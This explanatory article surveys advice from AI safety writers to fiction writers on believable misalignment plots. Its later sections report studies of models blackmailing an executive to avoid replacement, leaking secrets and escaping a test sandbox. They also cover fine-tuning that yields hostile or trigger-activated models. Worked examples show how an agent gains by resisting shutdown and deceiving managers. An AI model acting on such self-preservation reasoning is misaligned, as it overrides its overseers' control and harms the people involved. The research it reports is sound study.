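# Advice from AI safety writers to novelists and screenwriters on plausible misalignment plots

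## Who has advised writers about AI plots, and what do they say?

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Since at least 2012, some of them, along with campaigners and novelists who follow their work, have advised authors on how to write believable stories about an AI that departs from human intentions. Their advice appears in forum posts, essays, contest rules and talks. Many of them are annoyed that almost everyone pictures the Terminator when dangerous AI is mentioned.

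Emilia Javorsky runs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* (2024), she recalls that when the institute first talked about AI risk, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in ...". She objects most to people imagining AI as a schemer, because real AI systems, in her view, have no malevolence or human intent.

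A writer then has to explain why a machine that doesn't hate anybody would do any harm. The advisers explain it with a few ideas from AI safety.

### The ideas behind the advice

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Suppose a phone company trains a system to reduce the number of customer complaints, and it does so by hiding the complaint form. The system was not hacked or broken, but the company asked for the wrong thing, which researchers call outer misalignment. A plot in which an AI causes a disaster by doing exactly what someone told it to do is a literal-wish story, which forum writers call a genie story.

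Developers can also specify the right goal and still train a system that pursues a different one. A cleaning robot trained only in houses where the dirt is by the front door may learn to head for front doors, even when there is no dirt there. Researchers call this inner misalignment. The goal that training produced, here reaching the door, is the system's learned goal.

The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined*, the brief for a 2024 creative contest, defines superintelligence as performance beyond the best human experts across a very wide range of mental tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. It would qualify if it could also negotiate better than the best diplomats, design better drugs than the best chemists, and outperform experts in most other kinds of mental work. The institute adds that many weaker systems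 working together could meet the definition, so a story about superintelligence doesn't need a single machine as its villain.

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with its other goals. A system whose only job is to keep a greenhouse warm has a reason to protect its electricity supply and prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't heat the greenhouse without power. This is true even though no engineer gave it a survival instinct. Staying on and acquiring money and computing power help with almost any job, so researchers expect systems with very different purposes to seek the same few things. They call this instrumental convergence.

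Orthogonality is the thesis that high intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A machine more intelligent than every living physicist might use all of that ability to make as many paperclips as possible, and its intelligence wouldn't necessarily lead it to want something else. This is a claim about what is possible, not a forecast that anyone will build such a machine. It matters for plots because, together with instrumental goals, it means that a machine with a trivial or even kind purpose can still end up fighting people over the off switch.

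### The main texts, 2012 to 2025

The oldest set of plot rules seems to be a joke, *The Evil AI Overlord List* (Armstrong, 2012). Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, posted ten tips "for an AI bent on destroying humanity" on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He modelled them on an older, well-known online list of mistakes that a fictional villain should avoid. His first and tenth tips are both "Humanoid robots? Really?" In between, he advises the AI to be at least as good at killing people as people already are, to make itself indispensable, to play nice until everything is in place, and then to finish the job in less than an hour.

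In his third tip, Armstrong tells the machine that if its attack would make a good film, it is doing it wrong. He was mocking the plots of existing films and did not explain how to write a better one, so a writer can use the list as advice only by asking what story remains once the machine stops making these mistakes. When a reader objected that an AI copied from a human brain would start out thinking in stories and having human motives, Armstrong agreed that such copies raise quite different issues from "true AIs".

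Eliezer Yudkowsky's guide covers intelligent characters of any kind, not only AIs. *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* (katydee, 2014), posted on LessWrong at the end of December 2014, announced that he had finished the guide, a series of posts for fiction writers. Yudkowsky is one of the founders of AI safety and wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction. He advises that clever characters should solve problems by thinking that the reader could have done too. The advice bears on AI plots because a superintelligence is the hardest clever character to write. *Yudkowsky's Guide to Writing Intelligent Characters* (Vaniver, 2016) linked to the guide again almost two years later. According to a comment under the first announcement, Wildbow, a writer of web serials, looked at the guide and replied, "I dunno, I just do what feels natural."

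Chris Noessel's *Untold AI* (2018) offers advice to screenwriters. Noessel published it on his website about interfaces in science fiction films while he was working with IBM. He surveyed films and television shows about AI and noted what each would lead a viewer to believe. He then collected manifestos on AI and listed what their writers thought society ought to do. Of those demands, 22 had some counterpart on screen and 27 had none. To decide which of the screen's lessons were false, he relied on a list of AI myths from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, so his standard partly reflects that group's views.

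Noessel found that when an AI is the villain, it is "often wrong for no reason or a silly reason." Such films make it evil by nature or give it a human motive such as revenge. He wanted them to show how the AI goes bad. One of his story ideas follows five colony ships on a long voyage, each with an AI that has developed differently because its crew was different. Four of the crews die, each because it failed to manage one of the risks. He acknowledged that writers avoid some of this material because designing software is slow, repetitive and hard to film. He presented the study again in a recorded conference talk in 2020.

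*AI Fables*, posted in March 2023 by a fiction writer under the name Bard, asks for advice as much as it gives it. Bard had read a list of messages that Holden Karnofsky, a funder and analyst of AI risk, wanted to see spread, but preferred not to put such conclusions into stories. "I'm allergic to propaganda," Bard wrote. The post instead proposes smaller ideas that a story could include and that readers could use to reach their own view. These include orthogonality, instrumental convergence, the fact that nobody can easily see what goes on inside a neural network (the kind of program behind today's AI), and the possibility that a system might behave well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

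Bard thought that old tales of djinns and golems already cover outer misalignment, and asked for a fable that would do the same for inner misalignment. In the comments, someone who had once written about genie stories warned authors against using them at all, arguing that deep learning doesn't let anyone make a superintelligence want a particular thing. Another reader disagreed, saying the stories still teach people to be careful what they ask for.

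The Future of Life Institute's brief followed in 2024. Entries could be in nearly any medium, including fiction, and had to explain what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. The judges gave most weight to how well a work conveyed the risks, but they also wanted it to be consistent with the science or plausible in the real world. The institute is a campaign group, and its brief took a side, telling entrants that humanity should expect to lose control of superintelligent machines by default. Even so, its reading list had a section of counter-arguments, including Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*.

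In 2025, a LessWrong member who said they had no experience as a director or screenwriter proposed that somebody fund a blockbuster about human extinction by AI. The film would build slowly towards the catastrophe, without a scene in which a famous actor explains the theory at a blackboard. People who replied wanted it to open in the world exactly as it is today, and one pointed out that the AI need not be intentionally evil.

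Max Harms published the fullest statement of an author's duties in the same year, in an essay called *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*. It came out on the same day as his novel *Red Heart*, a thriller about China and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Harms describes himself as an alignment researcher in *Red Heart is Now Available*, the newsletter where the essay first appeared. He asks authors to get the facts right and to make clear to readers when a story departs from them. When authors are unsure how something would really happen, he suggests drawing attention to the question and letting readers think about it before the plot answers it.

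Harms also complains that "approximately zero" stories are grounded in the technology that now exists, and that in most recent ones the AI is at best a weird human. When Armstrong wrote his list, he could write about AI in general because nobody had one to look at. In Harms's view, an author who has learned about orthogonality and instrumental goals now also has to learn how language models actually behave.

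### Advisers, critics and the missing handbook

These people are researchers, campaigners, a designer and some writers of prose fiction, and few have made a film or a television series. They have more authority on how an AI might behave than on how to hold an audience for two hours. A few write for a living. *When can writing fiction change the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by a novelist who had lived for five years on self-published variations on *Pride and Prejudice* and decided to spend part of the working week on novels about AI. Others in the same circle have doubted that the effort is worth it. In *Could realistic depictions of catastrophic AI risks*, also on that forum, the writer thought it very unlikely that realistic fiction about AI danger would justify the resources it took.

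Not all experts who work with storytellers want misalignment plots. Stanford University invited 11 filmmakers and AI researchers to a workshop in 2024 and had them turn research papers into scenes. Levent (2025) reports in *Stories for the Future 2024* that every scene had to include an AI, but none could be about AI as a threat or about whether an AI is a person.

Much of what looks like advice is film criticism. Yudkowsky's technical book *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) has an appendix that sorts videos under "Accurate and Inaccurate Depictions". In the satire *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), an AI researcher in Los Angeles laments that the field has produced nothing truly evil apart from a first step, the Microsoft paper clip. Armstrong told the film magazine Empire in 2023 that "All AI movies get it really, really wrong", because humans make them for other humans and mostly about humans.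 Fox News' *New Fox Nation special explores dangers of AI* reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, took part that same year in a programme about what Hollywood gets right and wrong.

A screenwriter could work out a rule from any of these criticisms, but none of the critics was instructing screenwriters. So a film that avoids the faults Armstrong complained about in a magazine is weak evidence that anybody advised its makers. Influence is easier to show for writers who entered the institute's contest, because they had its instructions.

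Nobody seems to have collected the direct advice into a handbook. The New Zealand Writers Guild publishes *AI Advice: Handbook for Screenwriters*, but it deals with generative AI as a tool and a threat in the writer's own job. Javorsky once sat on a television festival panel with screenwriters, but that discussion was also about using AI to write, according to /Film's *What Would It Look Like If Screenwriters Embrace AI?*.

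Hollywood, Health & Society (2024) would be the obvious publisher for such a handbook. It supplies television writers with experts and tip sheets, and says it has contributed to 2,600 aired storylines. It has worked with the Future of Life Institute more than once. Its *Slaughterbots to Utopias* records a June 2022 event where Javorsky and the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre met writers and producers to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. But a drone that kills the people its owners want dead is not misaligned, because it is doing what they intended. There is no sign that the service has issued a tip sheet on AI that pursues goals of its own.

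### The rules that recur

Without a handbook, a writer has to look for what the advisers repeat, and three rules come up most often.

The first piece of advice is to leave out robot bodies and malice. Armstrong's list begins and ends with robot bodies, while Javorsky and Noessel were more concerned with malice. The advice doesn't rule out a malicious machine. Armstrong told a reader that an AI with malevolent goals would act on them, just as it would act on lethally indifferent ones.

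The advisers would base the machine's motive on instrumental goals. Whatever the AI is ultimately for, it comes into conflict with people because it needs to stay switched on or needs something they have. *AI Fables* recommends instrumental convergence as a guide to how an AI would probably behave, and Noessel similarly dislikes villains that are bad "for no reason."

Armstrong demanded a competent AI in nearly every line of his advice, and Yudkowsky demanded competence of clever characters in general. If a superintelligence outperforms the best human strategists, a plot cannot depend on it missing something an ordinary viewer would notice.

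## Why are writers told to leave out robot bodies and hatred?

The Terminator films combined a murderous computer with a murderous android, so AI safety writers tend to advise against robots and malice in a single rule. They have a separate reason for each part, however. They think a dangerous AI wouldn't need a body and wouldn't need to hate anyone. A writer can accept one of these claims and reject the other, and recent evidence bears on them in different ways.

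### Harm without a body

An AI with an internet connection can send messages under a false name, break into computers and pay people who don't know who they are working for. If the AI in a novel wants a laboratory closed, it could send an android with a shotgun, but forging a letter from the fire inspector costs almost nothing and doesn't alert anybody that a hostile AI exists.

An article on fiction from AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, calls killer androids unlikely. It has a joking footnote about why anyone would build a killer robot in human form when it is "so inefficient". Legs and hands are useful for climbing stairs, turning door handles and using tools designed for people, but a weapon has little need to do these things and doesn't need a face.

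Even in the Terminator films, Skynet, the military AI behind the androids, does most of its killing without a body. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022) points out that its decisive act is a nuclear attack, which happens offscreen. In Terminator 2, Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it expects the Russians to fire back and kill its enemies in America. Only afterwards does it send an android back in time, to get rid of one man.

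A real incident in July 2026 involved no robots either. Rojas (2026) recounts in *Forget Skynet* that OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that kept them off the internet and reached the systems of outside organisations.

### Harm without hatred

The advisers object that nobody explains where a machine's hatred would come from. The best collection of these complaints is by skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who disagrees with them. In a 2018 interview that skluug quotes, Yudkowsky said that nobody on his side of the argument thinks processors will break the laws of physics and spontaneously start wanting to hurt people. "Everything here is supposed to be cause and effect," he said. In 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper called the picture of robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" ridiculous. In Scientific American, Javorsky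 made a similar complaint about scheming machines.

The advisers replace hatred with indifference and a conflicting goal. A machine can kill people who are in the way of its goal without having any feelings about them, and people would so often be in the way because of the machine's instrumental goals. A reader who commented on Yglesias's essay compared this to how humans wipe out other species without hating them.

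The conflicting goal can come from an ordinary request, like the phone company's wish for fewer complaints. Rojas cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a catastrophe requires only a very capable machine and people who can't fully state what they want.

Rojas thinks HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a more useful warning than Skynet. HAL has orders to give the astronauts accurate information and to hide the purpose of their mission from them, and it can't do both. It kills one astronaut and others in suspended animation, and tries to keep the last one out of the ship. It doesn't need to dislike any of them to do this. In an early screenplay by Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, Mission Control diagnoses the conflict between HAL's "truth programming" and its instructions to lie.

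An AI can plan a murder without hatred, as HAL does. AI safety writers accept plots in which an AI intends to kill people, as long as the novelist or screenwriter knows why.

### The defence of The Terminator

In *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*, skluug argues that the advisers are wrong about the Terminator films. In the first film, a resistance fighter explains that the defence computers came to see all people as a threat, including those on their own side. In the second, Skynet starts learning rapidly, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Neither explanation involves hatred, and Schwarzenegger plays the android as a killer without emotions. skluug suspects that some critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, whose machine villain gives an impassioned speech calling humanity a plague.

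The first two Terminator films give different explanations for Skynet's attack. Yglesias reads the first as a story about an instruction taken too literally, in which someone told the system to eliminate threats and it decided that everybody was one. In the sequel, the operators really are a threat to Skynet, because it can't achieve its goals if they shut it down. Researchers who worry about AI take both possibilities seriously.

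Yglesias also likes the films' politics. In Terminator 2 the heroine, Sarah Connor, tries to prevent the catastrophe by destroying the research programme that leads to Skynet, but the third film reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias finds this realistic, because the American armed forces are competing with those of Russia and China, and none will stop for fear that the others won't. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, a later commentary in the same spirit, calls for laws to keep humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. AISafety.info names Hein de Haan as another writer who has objected to dismissing the films. Its article lists the defenders' main points, including the arms race and the fight over shutdown, but advises readers to treat such comparisons as illustrations rather than arguments.

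skluug claims no expertise and concedes a good deal. The time travel is absurd. The script describes Skynet as "a new order of intelligence", yet its war with the humans is a roughly fair fight in which the machines never do anything very clever. skluug's explanation is that there would be no film if the humans had no chance. On this point real AI risk would be "worse than Terminator".

The journalist Dylan Matthews, another critic of the comparison, misread an AI safety scenario as well as the film. He argued in Vox that an AI disaster would be creepier than The Terminator, citing in part the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's description of AI systems that seek influence. Matthews took this to mean influence over people's minds. Christiano replied that he meant resources in general and gave control of the military as a central example, which brings the scenario much closer to Skynet.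 A commenter under skluug's essay, evidently Matthews, admitted to not having seen the film in a while.

skluug thinks the real motive for rejecting the comparison is embarrassment. People find The Terminator silly, and researchers don't want to look silly. But if a researcher denies that the danger is like The Terminator and then describes machines killing everyone, listeners will wonder what they have missed. A critic whose objection appears in *followup on terminator*, another post on the forum, answered that looking silly has a price. Many engineers and policy experts are sceptical already, and they may conclude that the whole worry came from a film. The reply was that it depends on the audience.

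Some critics would object to a Skynet story even if the AI had more plausible motives. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun dismiss AI takeover as a misunderstanding of the technology and a distraction from likelier risks. But they describe HAL as turning on its crew "in an act of self-preservation", so they don't accuse that story of relying on hatred.

skluug, Yglesias, Yudkowsky and Piper mostly agree about what a writer should put in a plot. All four want a machine that has a reason for what it does. They disagree about whether Skynet has one, and judging by the dialogue, skluug is right. They hardly disagree about bodies, since Yglesias drops the androids in his subtitle. A screenwriter who follows the advice "don't write The Terminator" might cut the shutdown scene and the arms race, which are the most realistic things in the film.

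### Models that talk like villains

Javorsky's view that AI systems have no malevolence in them became harder to state without qualification in 2025. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that a language model began to recommend enslaving humanity after they gave it extra training in a narrow skill, although nobody had trained it to do that. They published a fuller account in *Nature* a year later.

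In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they continued training the finished model on a small set of new examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with some code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without warning the user about it. Afterwards, as expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

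The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, and one suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The rate rose to about 50% with the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

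Betley and colleagues suspect that the model turned hostile because it picked up on the apparent intent behind the examples, in which an assistant quietly sabotages someone who asked for help. They trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for it, for example for teaching. That model didn't turn hostile, so bad code alone doesn't explain the result. Models trained on secure code didn't turn hostile either. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them, but didn't show the same broad hostility.

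Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. One group found that the extra training had strengthened a "toxic persona" feature inside affected models, a pattern of internal activity that then switched on for unrelated questions too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compared models that had become bad in general with models that had learned only the narrow fault. The general version fitted the training examples better and was harder to disturb, so it can be easier to train a model to behave badly in general than to teach it a single fault.

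Betley and colleagues call the models' behaviour diffuse and "non-goal-directed", which sets these villains apart from Skynet. They also caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. A model that says AIs should rule the world isn't necessarily working towards that. It may only be playing a part. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, some researchers suspect that models learn such parts from stories about rogue AI.

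Still, an AI that says hateful things is no longer a technical error in a script. A writer could have a contractor fine-tune a company's model on sloppy code, and a week later the model could tell a customer that humans belong in chains. This gives the audience a cause for the hatred, which Yudkowsky asked for and Noessel found lacking in many films. A thriller writer might also use the finding that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when a particular word appears in the user's message. The hostility could then stay hidden until somebody types that word.

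The rule still holds where it concerns motive. Hatred with no cause is as weak an explanation as it was in 2018, and none of these experiments shows a model carrying out a long campaign against people because it loathes them. For that kind of plot, an indifferent machine with a conflicting goal is still easier to believe. The broader idea that a hostile machine is always cartoonish was mostly a reaction to The Terminator, or to how people remembered it.

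### Robots that can't do the laundry

Sceptics about AI risk have also pointed to AI's lack of a body. Yglesias quotes a BBC article that played down killer cyborgs partly because AI systems were "a long way off being able to control a body". He called this a red herring, since a computer can fire a missile without having a body. His answer still works, but the sceptics' premise is much weaker than when he wrote in 2022.

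The change was quick even within 2026. By August, the Frontier Red Team at the AI company Anthropic had reported that leading language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and that they could not control a humanoid without a pre-trained controller. On November 10, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for robots, which turns camera images and instructions into movements.

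DeepMind and its partners tested the model in a humanoid called Apollo 2 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the robot's speed, so it is hard to say how close this is to ordinary factory labour. Progress in DeepMind's laboratory tests was uneven. According to another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%, but success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan reached only 52%.

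Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models, the kind people use for writing and programming. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the firm had each model control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

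OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra made no mistakes on the toy piano or the abacus, and every model could walk the robot to a destination. The models did much worse at housework: across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. These robots were simulated, and Anthropic had connected its models to robots in other ways, so the results don't measure exactly how much the models improved after August.

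Armstrong's "Humanoid robots? Really?" was a fair joke about films in 2012, but it has dated as a statement about what machines can do, and it may date further. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of tests for humanoids admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could manage with cameras and simple grippers. A writer can now put a humanoid on a factory floor in a story set in the present day, though for now it would be more believable sorting brackets than hunting someone through a ruined city.

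An AI in a story also no longer has to design its own androids, because it could take over commercial robots. Companies already worry about a human doing something similar. DeepMind released its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, with a test of whether people can trick a robot's AI into unsafe behaviour, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives the model's resistance rate as 99.5%. A plot about a tricked robot, like one about killer drones, isn't about misalignment unless the AI has a goal of its own.

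None of this changes the argument that a dangerous AI doesn't need a body. The models that got out of OpenAI's test environment in July did so entirely over computer networks. Months later, the best of their successors failed to load a washing machine. A story can include a robot if the plot has a use for one, but the AI should be dangerous before the robot arrives.

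## How is the machine supposed to get its motive?

If the machine doesn't hate people, the writer needs another reason for a machine with a harmless job to end up fighting them. In AI safety writing, that reason is usually a short calculation.

### From deliveries to the off switch

Suppose a shipping firm puts an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, in charge of its deliveries. The agent's only aim is to complete as many deliveries as possible. If it is left running, it completes 95% of them. But there is a 10% chance that the managers will switch it off before it starts, in which case it completes none. That lowers the share it can expect to complete to 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%. Preventing the shutdown would bring the share back up to 95%, so the agent has a reason to prevent it.

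The agent isn't afraid of anything. Staying on is worth 9.5 points to it because a shutdown would lose it that many deliveries on average, and it would accept any method of staying on that lost it fewer. Even cutting the risk of shutdown only from 10% to 4% would help, because it would still expect to complete 91.2% of its deliveries.

People matter to this agent because they can switch it off. To the agent, a cautious manager is the same kind of obstacle as a broken engine, except that the agent can lie to the manager. It also has a reason to acquire more lorries, money and computing power, some of which other people are using.

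The job doesn't have to be deliveries. This is a case of instrumental convergence, a thesis the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. According to AISafety.info, most films about AI takeover already follow this pattern, since the machine usually wants control as a means to something else.

The argument has gaps. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, one of which could be respect for what people want. If the shipping agent counted disobeying a manager as a loss of 20 points, resisting would leave it with 75, and it would do better to accept the risk of shutdown. The plot therefore needs a reason why the agent doesn't care about obedience, or cares too little.

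Thorstad also discusses a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, stop people from pressing it or press it itself. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when it keeps running will stop people from pressing the button, and one that prefers what happens after a shutdown will press it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't mind having tampered with the button. Thorstad's counterexample is his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when he asks.

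*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a mathematical study of a robot and a person who can turn it off, shows that the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working if it is unsure what its goal is really worth and treats the person's decision as information. Suppose the shipping agent believes that managers would stop it only on the one day in ten when the cargo is contaminated medicine, and that delivering that medicine would be as bad as losing 200 points. Its expected score would then be 65.5 if it disabled the switch and 85.5 if it left the switch alone. A writer can therefore make the agent dangerous by making it certain that it already knows what everybody wants.

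### One plot with three motives

A thriller could have the agent lock the shipping firm's managers out of the depot after they decide to switch it off. The writer could give the agent any of three motives without changing that event.

If the agent's motive is hatred of the staff, the deliveries no longer matter to the plot. The agent might have read the drivers' jokes about it and, once the doors lock, read them back over the loudspeaker. The scene is easy to write and an actor would enjoy it, but the same speech would work in a hospital or a submarine. The audience also learns to watch for ill will, which would make a polite and helpful machine look safe.

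In the literal-wish story, the director has just lost a contract and types an order that no parcel may ever leave the depot late. A parcel that never leaves can't leave late, so the agent keeps every delayed parcel inside, including a box of insulin, and locks out the staff who come to collect it. The scene to write is the director rereading the order while people hammer on the door. An audience will understand at once that the order was badly worded, and may also conclude that better wording would have saved everyone.

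With a learned goal, people give the machine a sound instruction, but it learns a different goal in training. Engineers train a delivery agent on thousands of simulated days and reward it for completed deliveries. Every completed round ends with an empty van, and the agent learns to pursue empty vans instead. Nobody can tell the difference until a flood closes the roads. The agent still plans routes well, but it directs the drivers to a supermarket car park, where they unload everything and drive home. When the managers come to switch it off and retrain it, it locks the doors, because a retrained system would stop emptying vans.

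This version needs two scenes. In the first, the engineers celebrate a perfect trial as the empty vans arrive behind them. In the second, after the flood, one of them checks the order and the scoring rule and can't find a mistake in either. The audience learns that a correct instruction and a perfect test record don't prove that a machine has the right goal. This lesson is harder to dramatise, and it is close to the fable about inner misalignment that *AI Fables* asked for.

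The van story is invented, but researchers have produced the same failure in a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often dodged the enemies, missed the coin and ran to the end. They counted these runs separately from those in which it died or got stuck, because you can tell what goal an agent has learned only if it pursues that goal well. The vans likewise have to take an excellent route to the car park, because if they got lost, the audience would think the software had crashed.

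More varied training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents handled coins anywhere in the level if the coin's position had varied within the last fifth of the level during training. A novelist therefore needs a reason the firm never simulated a flood, such as a deadline. The engineers needn't look stupid for failing to predict the result, because researchers still know little about how a series of training stages shapes an agent's goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this by comparing agents from more than 100 training procedures in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

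A sharp viewer may ask why the agent didn't learn to want deliveries. *AI Goals Forecast* raises the same objection in a supplement to *AI 2027*, forecasters' detailed scenario of how AI could escape human control. Many stand-ins for the intended goal would earn high marks in training, but so would the intended goal itself. *What goals will AIs have?* lists other goals an AI might learn, including a partly correct version of the written rules and a desire for a high training score.

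The forecasters had to choose one of these motives for their own story. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland recalls that they had the AIs come to value instrumental goals for their own sake. He thinks they gave that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and says any specific goal would have been unlikely. A novelist can likewise choose a motive that is plausible without being the most probable one.

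### The argument over wishes

Yudkowsky, who warned writers off genie stories in a comment on *AI Fables*, had used the form himself. In 2007 he divided genies into those you can safely ask to do what you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those too weak or stupid to be in either group. So he was never promising that careful wording would work. By 2023 he thought the stories were misleading for a different reason. He argued that developers can't give a system preferences that will stay the same as it becomes smarter, so they can't get the wish into the system at all.

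The reader who replied wasn't convinced that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would lead to human-level systems. Even if it did, people might find a way to give those systems particular orders, and then the wording of the wish would still matter.

Another commenter posted a scene from the serial novel *Soul Bound* in which a singer practises making wishes with three genies. She asks the first two for a sausage. The second shows her that its sausage would kill her, and she avoids this by telling it to read her mind and do what she would approve of. The last genie is friendly, but it grants only one wish and can never be stopped. She asks it for good and meaningful lives for everybody, and it fills the universe with orchestras, wiping out alien species to make room. This is a literal-wish story, but the singer runs out of better wordings, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view than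 to his opponent's.

The thread also contains a story that had circulated as news. As *AI Fables* readers heard it, in a simulation, a US Air Force drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator for calling off some of the strikes. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. The Air Force officer who had told the story then explained that it was a thought experiment and "we've never run that experiment". It is a well-made plot because the drone has the same motive as the shipping agent, and each new rule leads it to do damage somewhere else.

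Language models are good at working out what people mean, which creates a problem for present-day plots that Yudkowsky's objection doesn't cover. AISafety.info notes that some people therefore expect fewer disasters from wishes taken literally, though researchers still disagree. If a fictional chatbot kept insulin in a depot because of a careless sentence, many users would think it less intelligent than the chatbots they already use.

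The wording of an order still matters. Anthropic's June 2025 experiments, *Agentic misalignment*, gave Claude Opus 4 one of eight goals and a chance to leak its employer's secrets when the company's plans conflicted with that goal. It leaked them in 84% of runs when its instructions put individual autonomy first, and in 2% when they put ethical principles first. The model understood both instructions. In a story about current systems, an AI that understands its orders and takes them too seriously is easier to defend than one that misunderstands them.

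### Alex, Kyle and the five o'clock shutdown

In the main experiment, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. Each played Alex, an agent that reads a fictional firm's email and can send messages without approval. Its instructions were to serve American interests. From the email it learned that the firm was taking a more global direction, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it with a system that shared the new outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair. Anthropic did not instruct any model to use the affair against him.

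The researchers then separated the two pressures on the models. In one version, Alex faced replacement but had no assigned goal, and it read in the emails that its successor would have the same priorities. In another, Alex was not being replaced, but its goal conflicted with the firm's plans, and a supposed competitor asked it for secret documents. They ran each version 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking documents: goal conflict only |
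|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

GPT-4.1's behavior mostly fit the shipping argument. It blackmailed Kyle when its replacement would have abandoned its goal, but not when the replacement would have continued the same work. Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain. It blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs even when, according to the emails, the new system had the same priorities. If that was true, an agent that cared only about results had little to lose by being replaced. Anthropic suspected several causes, including a desire to survive, poor reasoning about what was good for the firm and distrust of the emails.

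When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone and there was only one leak, so the models weren't attacking people at random. Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail 37% of the time when told outright not to use personal affairs as leverage, down from 96% without that instruction.

### How contrived were the tests?

The obvious objection is that the researchers wrote the story so that Alex would misbehave. Anthropic admits most of this. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind and that nobody above him could be reached, which left blackmail as the only way to protect the goal. The researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to make Claude more likely to do harm. They mention a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which an affair mentioned in a short set of emails looks as if it was put there to be used.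 Most of the models were willing to let Kyle die in a more extreme version, which Anthropic called extremely contrived.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence that models try to preserve themselves as "weakly plausible". They couldn't rule out that the models were playing a role or just solving a puzzle. Their rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the odds of a disaster, and covers systems only up to mid-2025.

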